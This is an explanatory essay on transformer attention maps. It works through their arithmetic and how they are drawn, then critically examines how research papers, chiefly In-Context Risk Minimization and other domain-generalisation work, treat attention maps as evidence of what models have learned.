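# Attention maps as evidence of what a transformer has learned

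## What is an attention map, and what does one number in it measure?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of inputs by repeatedly mixing information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models and many image models now use some version of it. The mixing step is called attention. For each input, the network computes a set of positive numbers that determine how much information that input takes from each of the others. An attention map is a picture of those numbers, usually a grid of shaded cells or a heatmap laid over a photograph.

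Researchers often treat attention maps as evidence of what a network has learned. In the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues interpreted the maps in their appendix as showing different parts of the network doing different grammatical jobs. Whether a map can support such an interpretation depends first on what its numbers are, and the arithmetic behind them is short enough to go through in full.

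### From tokens to weights

A transformer mixes inputs called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into square patches and used the patches as tokens. In *Context is Environment* (2023), each token represents a whole picture. An ordinary image network first condenses each picture into a list of features, and a transformer similar to the language model GPT-2 then processes the sequence. A bright cell in an attention map may therefore concern part of a word, a patch of a picture or a whole picture.

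Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 numbers in the original model and 2,880 in the two open-weight language models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes. An attention head turns these vectors into one set of weights. It has three learned matrices, and multiplying a token's vector by each of them gives three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, compare the query to a question, the key to a measure of the token's relevance to that question, and the value to the information to pass on in response. The comparison is helpful, though the head produces all three vectors by multiplication alone.

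For the token at position *i*, the head computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token *j*, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It then divides each dot product by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, to get the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues added the division to help training. If the entries of both vectors vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so with 64 entries a typical dot product is about 8 in size. They suspected that values this large push the next step into a region where learning nearly stops.

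That next step is the softmax. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the attention weights. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad u_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight from query *i* to key *j*, and $u_i$ is the head's output at position *i*. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) describes the head as matching a query with the keys and returning an average of the values, weighted by the quality of the match. Training determines what counts as a good match, and a query and key that match well need not be similar in any ordinary sense. *LIG* (2026) defines an attention map as the matrix of the $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, so the map leaves out the weighted average of values.

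Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.107, gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the tokens' values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would output roughly 14.2. A token whose value was close to zero would add almost nothing, whatever its weight.

If the scores change from 2, 1 and 0 to −8, −9 and −10, the weights stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three poor matches therefore produce the same map as three good ones if the gaps are equal. If we instead keep the original scores and add a fourth token that also scores 2, the first token's weight drops from 0.665 to 0.399, although its own match with the query has not changed. One number in an attention map therefore measures how well a token matched the query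 relative to the other tokens available to that head, not its absolute relevance.

The shares must also add up to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains that each query must distribute a unit of attention mass across the sequence, even when no token holds anything useful. Much of that mass often goes to an attention sink, a single position that draws attention from many queries whatever they contain.

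In some recent models, the weights in a row need not sum to one. Each head in the gpt-oss models has an additional learned term in the denominator of the softmax, which OpenAI notes allows the head to attend to no token at all. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes this term as a way of diverting probability mass away from real tokens. Adding a term with a score of 3 to the example shrinks the visible weights to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, which sum to about 0.36. Their ranking stays the same, but anyone who assumes that the row sums to one will misread it.

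### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Each head produces one map per input, and a transformer has many heads. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and the layers run in sequence. The original transformer, a translation model, had six layers of eight heads each in the half that reads the source sentence.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each position as having a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. An attention layer is usually described as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results, so each head in a layer adds to the stream independently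 of the others. On this account, a head moves information from one position to another. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and separate matrices determine what is moved and how it is added to the stream at its destination.

An attention map describes one of many additions to the vector at each position. Most transformers also have a feed-forward block in each layer, which processes every position separately and has no attention map. After the first layer, the vector at the position of the word "cat" may also contain material that earlier heads added from elsewhere in the sentence. The labels along the edge of a map name the network's input tokens, so they don't fully describe what the head had to work with.

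For each input, a transformer produces one map per head in each layer. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 24 × 16 = 384 maps for BERT-Large, a Google language model. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 query heads, which gives 2,304. Groups of eight heads in that model share their keys and values to save memory. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that each head still has its own query and so its own pattern, which means sharing does not reduce the number of maps.

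Some cells in an attention map are dark because of the model's design rather than its training. A model that writes text from left to right must not use words it has yet to produce, so its designers add a causal mask, which sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero. GPT-2 has such a mask, so its maps are triangular, whereas BERT attends to the whole sentence at once. The first row of a GPT-2 map has a single cell with a weight of 1, because the first token can attend only to itself, while an evenly spread hundredth row has cells of 0.01. The top corner is bright because the weights in each row sum to 1 and the early rows divide that total among fewer cells. In the gpt-oss models, every second layer also restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens, so the map is blank outside that band.

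### How a map gets drawn

For text, the simplest map is a grid with one row per query and one column per key. Vig's tool, BertViz, instead draws lines between two copies of the sentence, with thicker lines for larger weights and a different colour for each head. It can also show the heads together as a page of thumbnails.

Dallain and colleagues use a typical procedure for images. They crop a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and divide it into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The model adds a classification token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for classification, so each head computes a 197 × 197 matrix of weights. Dallain and colleagues keep only the row in which the classification token is the query, drop that token's weight on itself, and arrange the remaining 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid. They use the resulting heatmaps, one per head, to choose which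 regions of the photograph to show to a classifier. Perfectly even attention would give each patch a weight of about 0.005, so a patch with a weight of 0.05 has ten times the even share but still supplies only a twentieth of the weighted average.

When each token is a whole picture, as in *Context is Environment*, the map is a row of thumbnails, each with a number. In that paper, the pictures in the row come from one environment, meaning a condition under which data were collected, such as one person's handwriting.

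Each of these figures depends on several choices that can considerably change what a reader sees, including which layer to show and how to handle the heads. Dallain and colleagues mostly use the last of twelve layers, while Vaswani and colleagues took their examples from layer 5 of 6. *Context is Environment* examined several heads and printed one. Dallain and colleagues take the largest weight that any head gives to each patch, and others average the heads. If one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B, the average is an even split that neither head computed, and the maximum shows both tokens at full brightness, with weights that total 2 instead of 1.

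Some methods also combine layers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of attention rollout that averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with a matrix in which every token attends only to itself (to represent the residual stream), and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) contrasts rollout with attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and looks for the strongest routes through the network. Both methods produce a heatmap over the input, but no single head computed the numbers in it.

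An attention map can show either the scores from before the softmax or the weights after it. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) shows the scores, averaged over all heads. In the three-token example, the scores fall in equal steps, but the first token's weight is 2.7 times the second's and 7.4 times the third's. The term "attention score" can be confusing because Vig uses it for the number after the softmax.

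The last choice is the colour scale. A scale that stretches from the smallest attention weight to the largest shows the same contrast whether the weights run from 0.005 to 0.006 or from 0 to 0.9. *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* (2026), which concerns models that trace nerve fibres in brain scans, drew one model's weights as matrices, BertViz lines, colours along the fibres and averages at each point in the brain, and rescaled them each time to make the values easier to interpret. This is reasonable, and the study reports it.

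### Saliency maps

A different family of heatmaps looks much the same, and papers sometimes call these attention maps too. A saliency map starts from a particular output, say the score that a classifier gives to the label "positive", and assigns each input a number for its part in producing that output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, sort the methods into three groups:

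- Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as an input changes. Some then multiply by the input itself, which turns a measure of sensitivity into one of contribution. If the output is 5*x* and *x* happens to be 0, the output is sensitive to *x*, yet *x* contributes nothing.
- Propagation methods start from the output and hand its value back through the network, layer by layer, until they reach the inputs.
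- Occlusion methods blank out one input at a time and record how far the output moves. For *n* inputs this takes *n* + 1 runs of the model.

The attention formula does not include the model's output, so a given head has the same map for a given input whether one asks why the model favoured "positive" or why it did not favour "negative". Bastings and Filippova add that saliency methods typically account for the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight reflects only one point on it. They conclude that someone who wants to know which inputs mattered to a prediction has no compelling reason to use attention, though they consider its role inside the model a good subject of research. They also caution that saliency methods can mislead. Some of these methods blank out a word and measure how the output changes, but the altered sentence may resemble nothing in the training data,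 and the output may change for that reason alone.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a hybrid, gradient-weighted attention, among its ways of visualising attention. This method multiplies attention weights by gradients. Readers often can't tell from a figure's caption alone which kind of map it shows.

### Observing and intervening

An attention map is an observation, made by running the model and recording what a head computed. An intervention involves changing an input, a weight or an internal state and measuring the effect on the output. Occlusion is a simple example. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as correlational evidence and holds that only interventions can establish which components drive a model's computations.

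The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish replacing the component's output with zeros from replacing it with its average over a dataset. They find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A knockout is narrower and blocks attention only between chosen positions, for instance by setting their score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. Knocking out the first token in the three-token example raises the other two weights from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. A knockout of this kind never only removes attention, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight among the remaining tokens.

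Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter saves the internal states from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt again with the state at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

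What the experiment can find depends on the prompts and the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, but not where it represents the landmark. Patching states from a working run into a corrupted one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests what is necessary to maintain it. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either breaks it.

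### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations of a model from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It can be either one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the forecast, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

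An attention map can hardly be unfaithful as a record of a softmax's output, so the question of faithfulness arises only when someone uses the map to explain a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap used this way as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. One can test this claim by erasing the parts the map marks as relevant, which should change the decision.

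Asking people whether an attention map looks right measures its plausibility, not whether it accurately shows what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model did.

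They also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, using proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

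## What have researchers concluded from attention maps?

People were reading attention maps before the transformer existed. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added an early form of attention to a recurrent network that translated English into French, and they plotted its weights as a grid with one language along each side. The bright cells mostly ran down the diagonal, because English and French generally use the same word order. Where French reverses the order, as in "zone économique européenne" for "European Economic Area", the bright cells reversed as well. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid word by word, because which word translates which doesn't depend on the network. Researchers now read maps over photographs, handwriting and robots' camera images in much the same way, usually without an independent answer to check them against.

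### A train, a bus and a pizza

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja study domain generalisation, which means training a model on data from several environments, or conditions of collection, so that it also works in a new one. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters, each writer is an environment. In Tiny ImageNet-C, a dataset of small photographs of 200 kinds of object, each environment is a type of image corruption, such as noise or blur. The usual baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training images from all environments and trains a model to classify each image separately.

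Gupta and colleagues propose In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM), which gives the model other images from the same environment as context. In each training step, they pick an environment at random, draw a sequence of images from it, and train a transformer to predict the label of each image in turn. When the model classifies the tenth image, it can attend to the nine before it, but not to their labels. At test time, the images arrive one by one from an environment that was not in the training data, and each joins the context for the next. For example, if each environment is one person's handwriting, forty characters by an unfamiliar writer may hold useful information about how that writer forms the forty-first.

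To see what the model uses from its context, Gupta and colleagues drew random sequences from the test environments and printed the weights that one head gives the images for a chosen query. They report that for one handwritten query, the head gives more weight to characters with at least two curved arcs and little to a partial circle. For another, it gives more weight to lines about as long as the query. When the query is a photograph of a bullet train, the head gives weight to other trains and also to a school bus. They take this to indicate a "semantic understanding of similarity".

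We can check this against the weights in the figure. In the train's row, six images have weights above zero: two bullet trains (0.23 and 0.16), a pizza (0.20), the school bus (0.15), and a mantis and a rocking chair (0.13 each). One of the trains may be the query itself, because the causal mask lets an image attend to itself. Even attention would give each image 0.167, so the bus is slightly below an even share, and the pizza is above both the bus and one of the trains. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives the effective number of images the head attends to. This would be 1 if a single image had all the weight and 6 if the weights were even. For this row it is about 5.7.

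The other row of photographs has a volleyball scene as its query. The largest weight, 0.24, goes to a picture labelled "academic gown", and a beach wagon gets 0.16, while the two pictures labelled "volleyball" get 0.15 and 0.11. Gupta and colleagues comment that the model discerns individuals across the images, apparently meaning that it picks out people. That may be right, since a picture of a gown usually has someone in it. But the standard of likeness is now having people in the picture, whereas for the train it was being a similar kind of object, and for the handwriting it was having similar strokes. The 2023 preprint of *Context is Environment* adds another standard when it reports that, if one interprets a handwritten query as a "2" rotated 90 degrees, the head also attends to other altered versions of "2". An observer who can choose the standard after seeing the weights will find some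 likeness to report in nearly any row.

Attention is more selective in the handwriting rows than in the photographs. In one handwriting row, the top weight among eight images is 0.32, about two and a half times what each image would get if the weights were equal. In the other, the top weight among nine images is 0.21, about twice the equal weight. For the train, the top weight is 1.4 times the equal weight.

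### Five kinds of claim

A picture like this can prompt at least five different conclusions, and they need different evidence.

- A pattern claim is about the weights alone, for instance that a head concentrates on a few images in each sequence. Testing it takes a count over many sequences.
- A similarity claim adds a reason: the weights are high because the model treats the two images as alike. This needs a measure of likeness that someone fixed before looking at the weights, and a way to exclude other causes, such as an attention sink.
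- A feature claim holds that the weights pick out features that matter in the environment. For a handwriting model this might be the way a writer closes a loop, and for a robot the object it has to grasp. Someone has to know, without consulting the map, which features those are.
- A use claim holds that the model's output depends on what the weights pick out. It calls for an intervention, such as replacing the trains in the context with other pictures and recording whether the predicted label changes.
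- An explanation claim holds that the pattern accounts for a particular prediction, or for the model's success in general. It needs a use claim to be true, and it also needs the rival explanations to fail.

These claims are not a sequence in which each one implies the one before it. For example, the use claim could be true and the similarity claim false if a model's output depended heavily on a context image that is nothing like the query.

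*Context is Environment* gives a theoretical example of an attention head that is useful because it does not look for similar inputs. The task is to output the share of earlier numbers that are larger than the current one. Gupta and colleagues show that a method which averages the context into a summary would need a summary that grows with the context, whereas a single attention layer can do the task with few parameters if it uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax. In their construction, the score for an earlier number $x_i$ and the current number $x$ is proportional to $x_i - x$, so the highest weights go to the numbers furthest above $x$.

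Most of the five claims appear in the paper, often in neighbouring sentences. Gupta and colleagues mainly conclude from the figure that ICRM learns to attend to a select few images, which is a pattern claim. They add that these images share the query's class or have similar features. This still describes the pattern, but the phrase about semantic understanding makes it a similarity claim, because it offers a reason why the bus receives weight. In their closing discussion, they write that ICRM learns about environmental features by attending to unlabelled images as they arrive, which is a feature claim. They then say that the model adapts to the test environment in this way and so generalises competitively, which is an explanation claim.

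The use claim is mostly implicit. Gupta and colleagues come closest to stating it in the preprint, where they explain why ICRM does well even without any context at test time. They say that training enables the model to identify the context images relevant to a query, that this results in better features than ERM learns, and that the attention figure shows examples of such selections. In the version published at ICLR 2024, they still attribute the better features to training with context, but only as a hypothesis, and they no longer cite the attention figure in that passage. The accuracy results do not show whether the better features come from selecting relevant images.

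### What the accuracy tables add

Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy in unseen environments with different numbers of context images. They also trained a variant, ICRM-Mix, on contexts drawn from the pooled training environments, and tested it in the same way. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | ICRM, 0 images | ICRM, 100 images | ICRM-Mix, 0 images | ICRM-Mix, 100 images |
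|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| ImageNet-R | style, such as origami | 58.9 | 57.4 | 60.5 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 39.3 |
| CIFAR10-C | corruption | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 90.7 |

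A little probability theory helps in reading these numbers. The paper's theory treats the images in a sequence as independent draws from one environment. Once we know the environment $e$, the context $C$ therefore holds no further information about the label $Y$ of an image $X$:

$$P(Y\mid X,C)=\sum_{e}P(Y\mid X,e)\,P(e\mid X,C)$$

An ideal predictor uses the context only in the last factor, as evidence about which environment the image comes from. ICRM-Mix's training data lacks this evidence because the other images in the context can come from any environment. Comparing the two models is therefore a rough test of whether information about the environment helps.

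Using the environment seems to help very little on Tiny ImageNet-C. A hundred context images raise the accuracy of both ICRM and ICRM-Mix by 0.9 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if a model benefits most from attending to images of the same or related classes, and the classes are spread evenly over the environments, the two versions should perform alike. The train picture fits this explanation, because the head slightly favours an image of the same class, a train, and nothing in the row relates to the type of corruption. The model could still be using the environment, since two trains under the same blur might be a good pair for working out what the blur does, but if so, it gains almost no accuracy by doing this.

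On FEMNIST, by contrast, context raises ICRM's accuracy by 9.1 points and ICRM-Mix's by only 3.3, and with 100 images ICRM leads by 6.9 points. On the writer each model handles worst, ICRM scores 70.6 and ICRM-Mix scores 62.9. The dataset's 62 classes cover digits, capitals and small letters, so a plain ring could be a zero or a letter O, and the writer's other characters may help to decide. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) states more generally that context can help when a single input does not reveal its environment. It is hard to tell who drew a single ring, whereas blur is visible in a single photograph.

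ICRM-Mix's 3.3-point gain with context is puzzling, because an ideal predictor trained on pooled contexts would ignore context. One possible reason is that a model trained on sequences of up to 100 images rarely has to classify an image without context, so it does this less well. If so, part of ICRM's gain has the same cause.

The FEMNIST results thus support a feature claim for the model as a whole, but not for the head in the figure. The head's attention to curved strokes might help the model learn how this writer draws curves, or it might only reflect the resemblance between curved characters. A head can also extract information about an environment without attending selectively. In a regression example from Gupta and colleagues, the target depends on the average of one variable in the environment. A head with equal weights computes an average, so the head that best captures such an environment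 could have a completely flat map.

Results on real data from an older method, Adaptive Risk Minimization (ARM), support the same point. ARM averages the context into one summary instead of selecting images for each query. With 100 images, it scores 84.6 on FEMNIST, 5.3 points above ERM, while ICRM scores 8.5 points above ERM. Selective attention may account for some of the remaining 3.2-point difference, but ARM achieves most of ICRM's improvement without it.

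The results on Tiny ImageNet-C, the source of the train picture, give the explanation claim little support. ICRM beats ERM by 7.4 points with 100 context images, but it already leads by 6.5 with none, and that lead cannot come from attending to context images. The architecture doesn't explain it either, since ERM with the same transformer scores 29.7. Something about training on sequences evidently helps, but it can't be the information a sequence carries about its environment, because ICRM-Mix does equally well.

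Gupta and colleagues also tested directly for environmental information by training a linear classifier to predict the environment from the model's internal representations of training images. The classifier was right up to 75% of the time for FEMNIST's 262 training writers and 98% for the angles in Rotated MNIST, compared with 70% and 91% for ICRM-Mix. The representations therefore contain information about the environment. This does not establish that the model uses it, because on FEMNIST ICRM-Mix's representations contain nearly as much of this information, yet ICRM-Mix gains far less from context.

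Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, which cites ICRM among the work closest to it. They trained a transformer to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with labelled examples as context. Its accuracy on the hardest group of images was essentially the same with 512 examples as with 2. Because the correct label for a given image never changed between sequences, the model could store the task in its weights and ignore the context. When they shuffled the entries of the image vectors differently for each sequence, the model began to use its examples. Tiny ImageNet-C may be similar, because a picture of a train has the same label under every corruption. Even if a model ignores its context, its attention heads still produce attention weights, which a researcher could print beside the images.

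### Better-looking maps as a reason for better accuracy

Other papers on domain generalisation compare maps from two models and treat one model's more sensible-looking maps as a reason for its higher score. In *TFS-ViT*, Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues (2023) train an image transformer while altering the style of some patches by mixing their statistics with those of another image. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they train on three of the styles and test on the fourth. Average accuracy rises from 84.9% to 87.3%. They show last-layer maps in which their model attends to features more indicative of the picture's content than the baseline does, and write that this leads to better generalisation.

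That explanation rests on a handful of pictures, but the paper also reports a relevant experiment, in which Noori and colleagues used the attention map to choose which patches to restyle. Choosing the patches with the highest weights gave 87.54% accuracy, the lowest 87.29%, and a random selection 87.27%. They conclude that highly weighted patches contain more discriminative features, but these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.4 points. Across all five of their datasets, random selection did better than attention-based selection with one of the two networks (66.95% against 66.37%) and slightly worse with the other (68.74% against 68.87%). The experiment doesn't directly test whether better maps cause better accuracy, but it gives little evidence that the highly weighted patches matter more than others.

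Riaz and Smeaton (2025), in *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation*, fine-tuned an image transformer called BEIT and report 94% on PACS. They conclude from the maps of 12 images that the model pays attention to shapes rather than backgrounds and ignores noise. They trained on images from all four styles and tested on other images from the same styles, whereas Noori and colleagues held one style out for testing. They acknowledge that unseen domains would be ideal. The easier test may therefore account for some of the success that the maps are supposed to explain.

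Riaz and Smeaton also altered the images, which makes their paper more informative than the maps alone. When they laid a grid over the object itself, accuracy on PACS fell to 83%, 66% and 66% as the grid became denser. When they extended a similar grid beyond the object's outline, accuracy fell to 57%, 28% and 25%. They reason that the second grid deforms the object's shape, and that the model relies on shape. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the model relied on the object's surroundings, which the second grid also covered.

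In the same paper, they also make a better-supported claim about attention patterns. For each head, they computed the attention-weighted average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, over whole test sets. In the later layers, these distances were long on PACS and Office-Home, where accuracy was high, and shorter on DomainNet, where accuracy was 70%. They suggest that long-range attention helps a model to generalise. This is hard to judge from three datasets, particularly when they differ as much as DomainNet, with 345 classes, and PACS, with seven.

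Recent papers still use attention maps as evidence of what a model relies on. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) presents a modified transformer whose maps are more focused on objects, and infers from the baseline's maps that the baseline often relies on spurious background features. One example is a cat that the baseline classifies correctly without attending to it. The model may have recognised the cat from its background, but the example is equally good evidence that the map fails to show what the model used. Only an intervention, such as replacing the background, could distinguish between these explanations. In another example, the baseline's map covers more of a dog than the new model's does, and the paper attributes such cases to diffuse spreading rather than meaningful focus. If more coverage counts in favour of the new model but less coverage doesn't count against it, the maps can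 hardly provide evidence against the paper's conclusion. The choice of map also matters. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) shows only the third layer's maps because they were the clearest.

Some of the "attention maps" in this literature contain no attention weights. *DGFamba* (2025) uses the term for a class activation map, and *CILP-FGDI* (2025), which concerns recognising the same person across cameras, uses it for the output of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based saliency method. *CILP-FGDI* reports that its model focuses less on "the environment" than the baseline does. Here "the environment" means the background of the photograph, so the finding has no direct bearing on whether a model has learned about an environment in Gupta and colleagues' sense.

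## Does a high attention weight mean that the model finds two inputs similar?

A head can give a high attention weight to inputs with nothing obvious in common, because it compares queries and keys, which are computed from the inputs using two different learned matrices. The dot product of a query and a key is large when both are long and point the same way, so *Visualizing and Understanding Patch Interactions in Vision Transformer* (2022) is fair in describing attention weights as coming from the "patchwise similarity" between queries and keys. But this common vocabulary encourages readings like that of Gupta and colleagues, who saw a head give weight to trains and a school bus for a picture of a train and took this as evidence that the model understands similarity.

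### The score as a learned comparison

Let $x$ be the vector at the query's position and $y$ the vector at the key's position. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, the dot product of query and key is

$$(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Ky)=x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,y=x^\top My,\qquad M=W_Q^\top W_K$$

Dividing by the square root of *d* gives the attention score. The examples below leave out the division to keep the numbers simple. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) point out in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that the two matrices affect the score only through their product $M$, so one can study $M$ alone. Before the division, the score is the sum of $x_aM_{ab}\,y_b$ over all pairs of coordinates. The entry $M_{ab}$ is the weight given to the product of coordinate *a* of the query's token and coordinate *b* of the key's token. If $M$ is the identity matrix, each coordinate is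 multiplied only by the same coordinate of the other token, and the score is the dot product of the two inputs.

$M$ can also discard much of a token's vector. In the original transformer, that vector has 512 entries but a query or key has only 64, so $M$ responds to at most 64 independent directions on each side. Two tokens can differ along the other 448 without affecting the score.

Suppose now that vectors have just two coordinates. The first is positive for vehicles and negative for animals, and the second is positive for red things and negative for blue ones. The query's token is (1, 1), a red vehicle. It can attend to (1, −1), a blue vehicle, or to (0, 1), a red object that is neither a vehicle nor an animal. The plain dot product is 0 for the blue vehicle and 1 for the red object, so the red object gets a weight of 0.731. Now let

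$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate no longer affects the scores, which become 1 for the blue vehicle and 0 for the red object, so the blue vehicle gets the weight of 0.731. Both heads respond to a similarity, but training determined which one, and the attention map does not show which it is.

Other matrices don't measure likeness at all. Let the only nonzero entry be in row 1, column 2:

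$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is now $x_1y_2$. If the first coordinate marks verbs and the second marks nouns, a verb (1, 0) has a score of 1 with a noun (0, 1), but the noun has a score of 0 with the verb. Each also has a score of 0 with itself, even though a token is identical to itself. In a sequence of only these two words, with no mask, the verb gives the noun 0.731 of its attention. The noun splits its attention evenly because both of its scores are zero.

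Language seems to need asymmetric comparisons. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric score can show that "bank" goes with "flooded", but not which of the two governs the other. Separate query and key matrices allow asymmetric scores because their product need not be symmetric.

Even with the plain dot product, a query can give little weight to an exact copy of itself, because the score depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Let $M$ be the identity again, and take two queries, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The keys are a copy of each query and a third vector, (5, 0). For the query (1, 1), the scores are 2 for its own copy, 0 for the other query's copy and 5 for (5, 0). The softmax weights are then 0.047, 0.006 and 0.946. The query (1, −1) also gives its own copy a weight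 of 0.047 and (5, 0) a weight of 0.946.

The reason is that both queries have a 1 in their first coordinate, where the key (5, 0) is large. Any query is the average of all queries plus its own deviation from that average. Here the average is (1, 0) and the deviations are (0, 1) and (0, −1). For both queries, the average part contributes 5 to the score of the key (5, 0) and 1 to the score of each of the others. The deviations contribute nothing to the score of (5, 0), but each raises the score of its query's own copy. A key like (5, 0) produces a bright column down the whole map, which is one way to get an attention sink. Anyone who looks at a single row will see only that the query attends strongly to this token, and may look for a resemblance between them.

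### Symmetry and direction in trained models

What would $M$ have to be like for the score to measure similarity? A useful way to answer this is to write $M$ as a sum of simple pieces, by a method called singular value decomposition:

$$x^\top My=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot y)$$

Each piece multiplies the amount of one feature in the query's token, $u_i\cdot x$, by the amount of another in the key's token, $v_i\cdot y$, and scales the product by a strength $\sigma_i$. If $u_i$ equals $v_i$ in every piece, the head compares the same features on both sides, and the score is an ordinary dot product of the two inputs after the same transformation. The matrix for verbs and nouns has a single piece, in which $u$ is (1, 0) and $v$ is (0, 1).

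For the two sets of features to be the same, $M$ must be symmetric, which means that swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves the score unchanged. Symmetry isn't enough on its own, because the matrix $-I$ is also symmetric, and with it each token attends most to its opposite.

Saponati and colleagues worked out how training affects the symmetry of $M$. When a model uses token *j* to help predict token *i*, training changes $M$ by a multiple of $x_ix_j^\top$, a table of the products of their coordinates. A model like BERT predicts missing words from the words on both sides, so any two tokens contribute in both directions in roughly equal amounts, and the sum of these changes is close to symmetric. A model like GPT only uses earlier tokens to predict later ones, so each pair contributes in only one direction. For such models, they prove that $M$ tends to develop more large columns than large rows. Each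 column multiplies one coordinate of the key's token, so a few of those coordinates come to have an outsized influence on the score.

They then measured symmetry in published models, including BERT, GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral, and in image and sound models. In every family they considered, models trained in both directions had more symmetric matrices than models trained in one direction. When they trained 12-layer models themselves, the one-directional ones had almost no symmetry, and in the middle layers $M$ was strongly skew-symmetric. A fully skew-symmetric $M$ is very unlike a similarity measure, because it reverses the sign of the score when the two tokens trade places and gives every token a score of zero with itself.

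Symmetry seems to help the two-directional models. Saponati and colleagues started some of them with symmetric matrices, and most reached a lower final loss. The 4-layer models needed 26% to 73% fewer passes through the data to match the ordinary ones, and the 12-layer models needed 0% to 35% fewer. But the matrices lost some symmetry during training, which suggests that even these models benefit from some comparisons that run in one direction.

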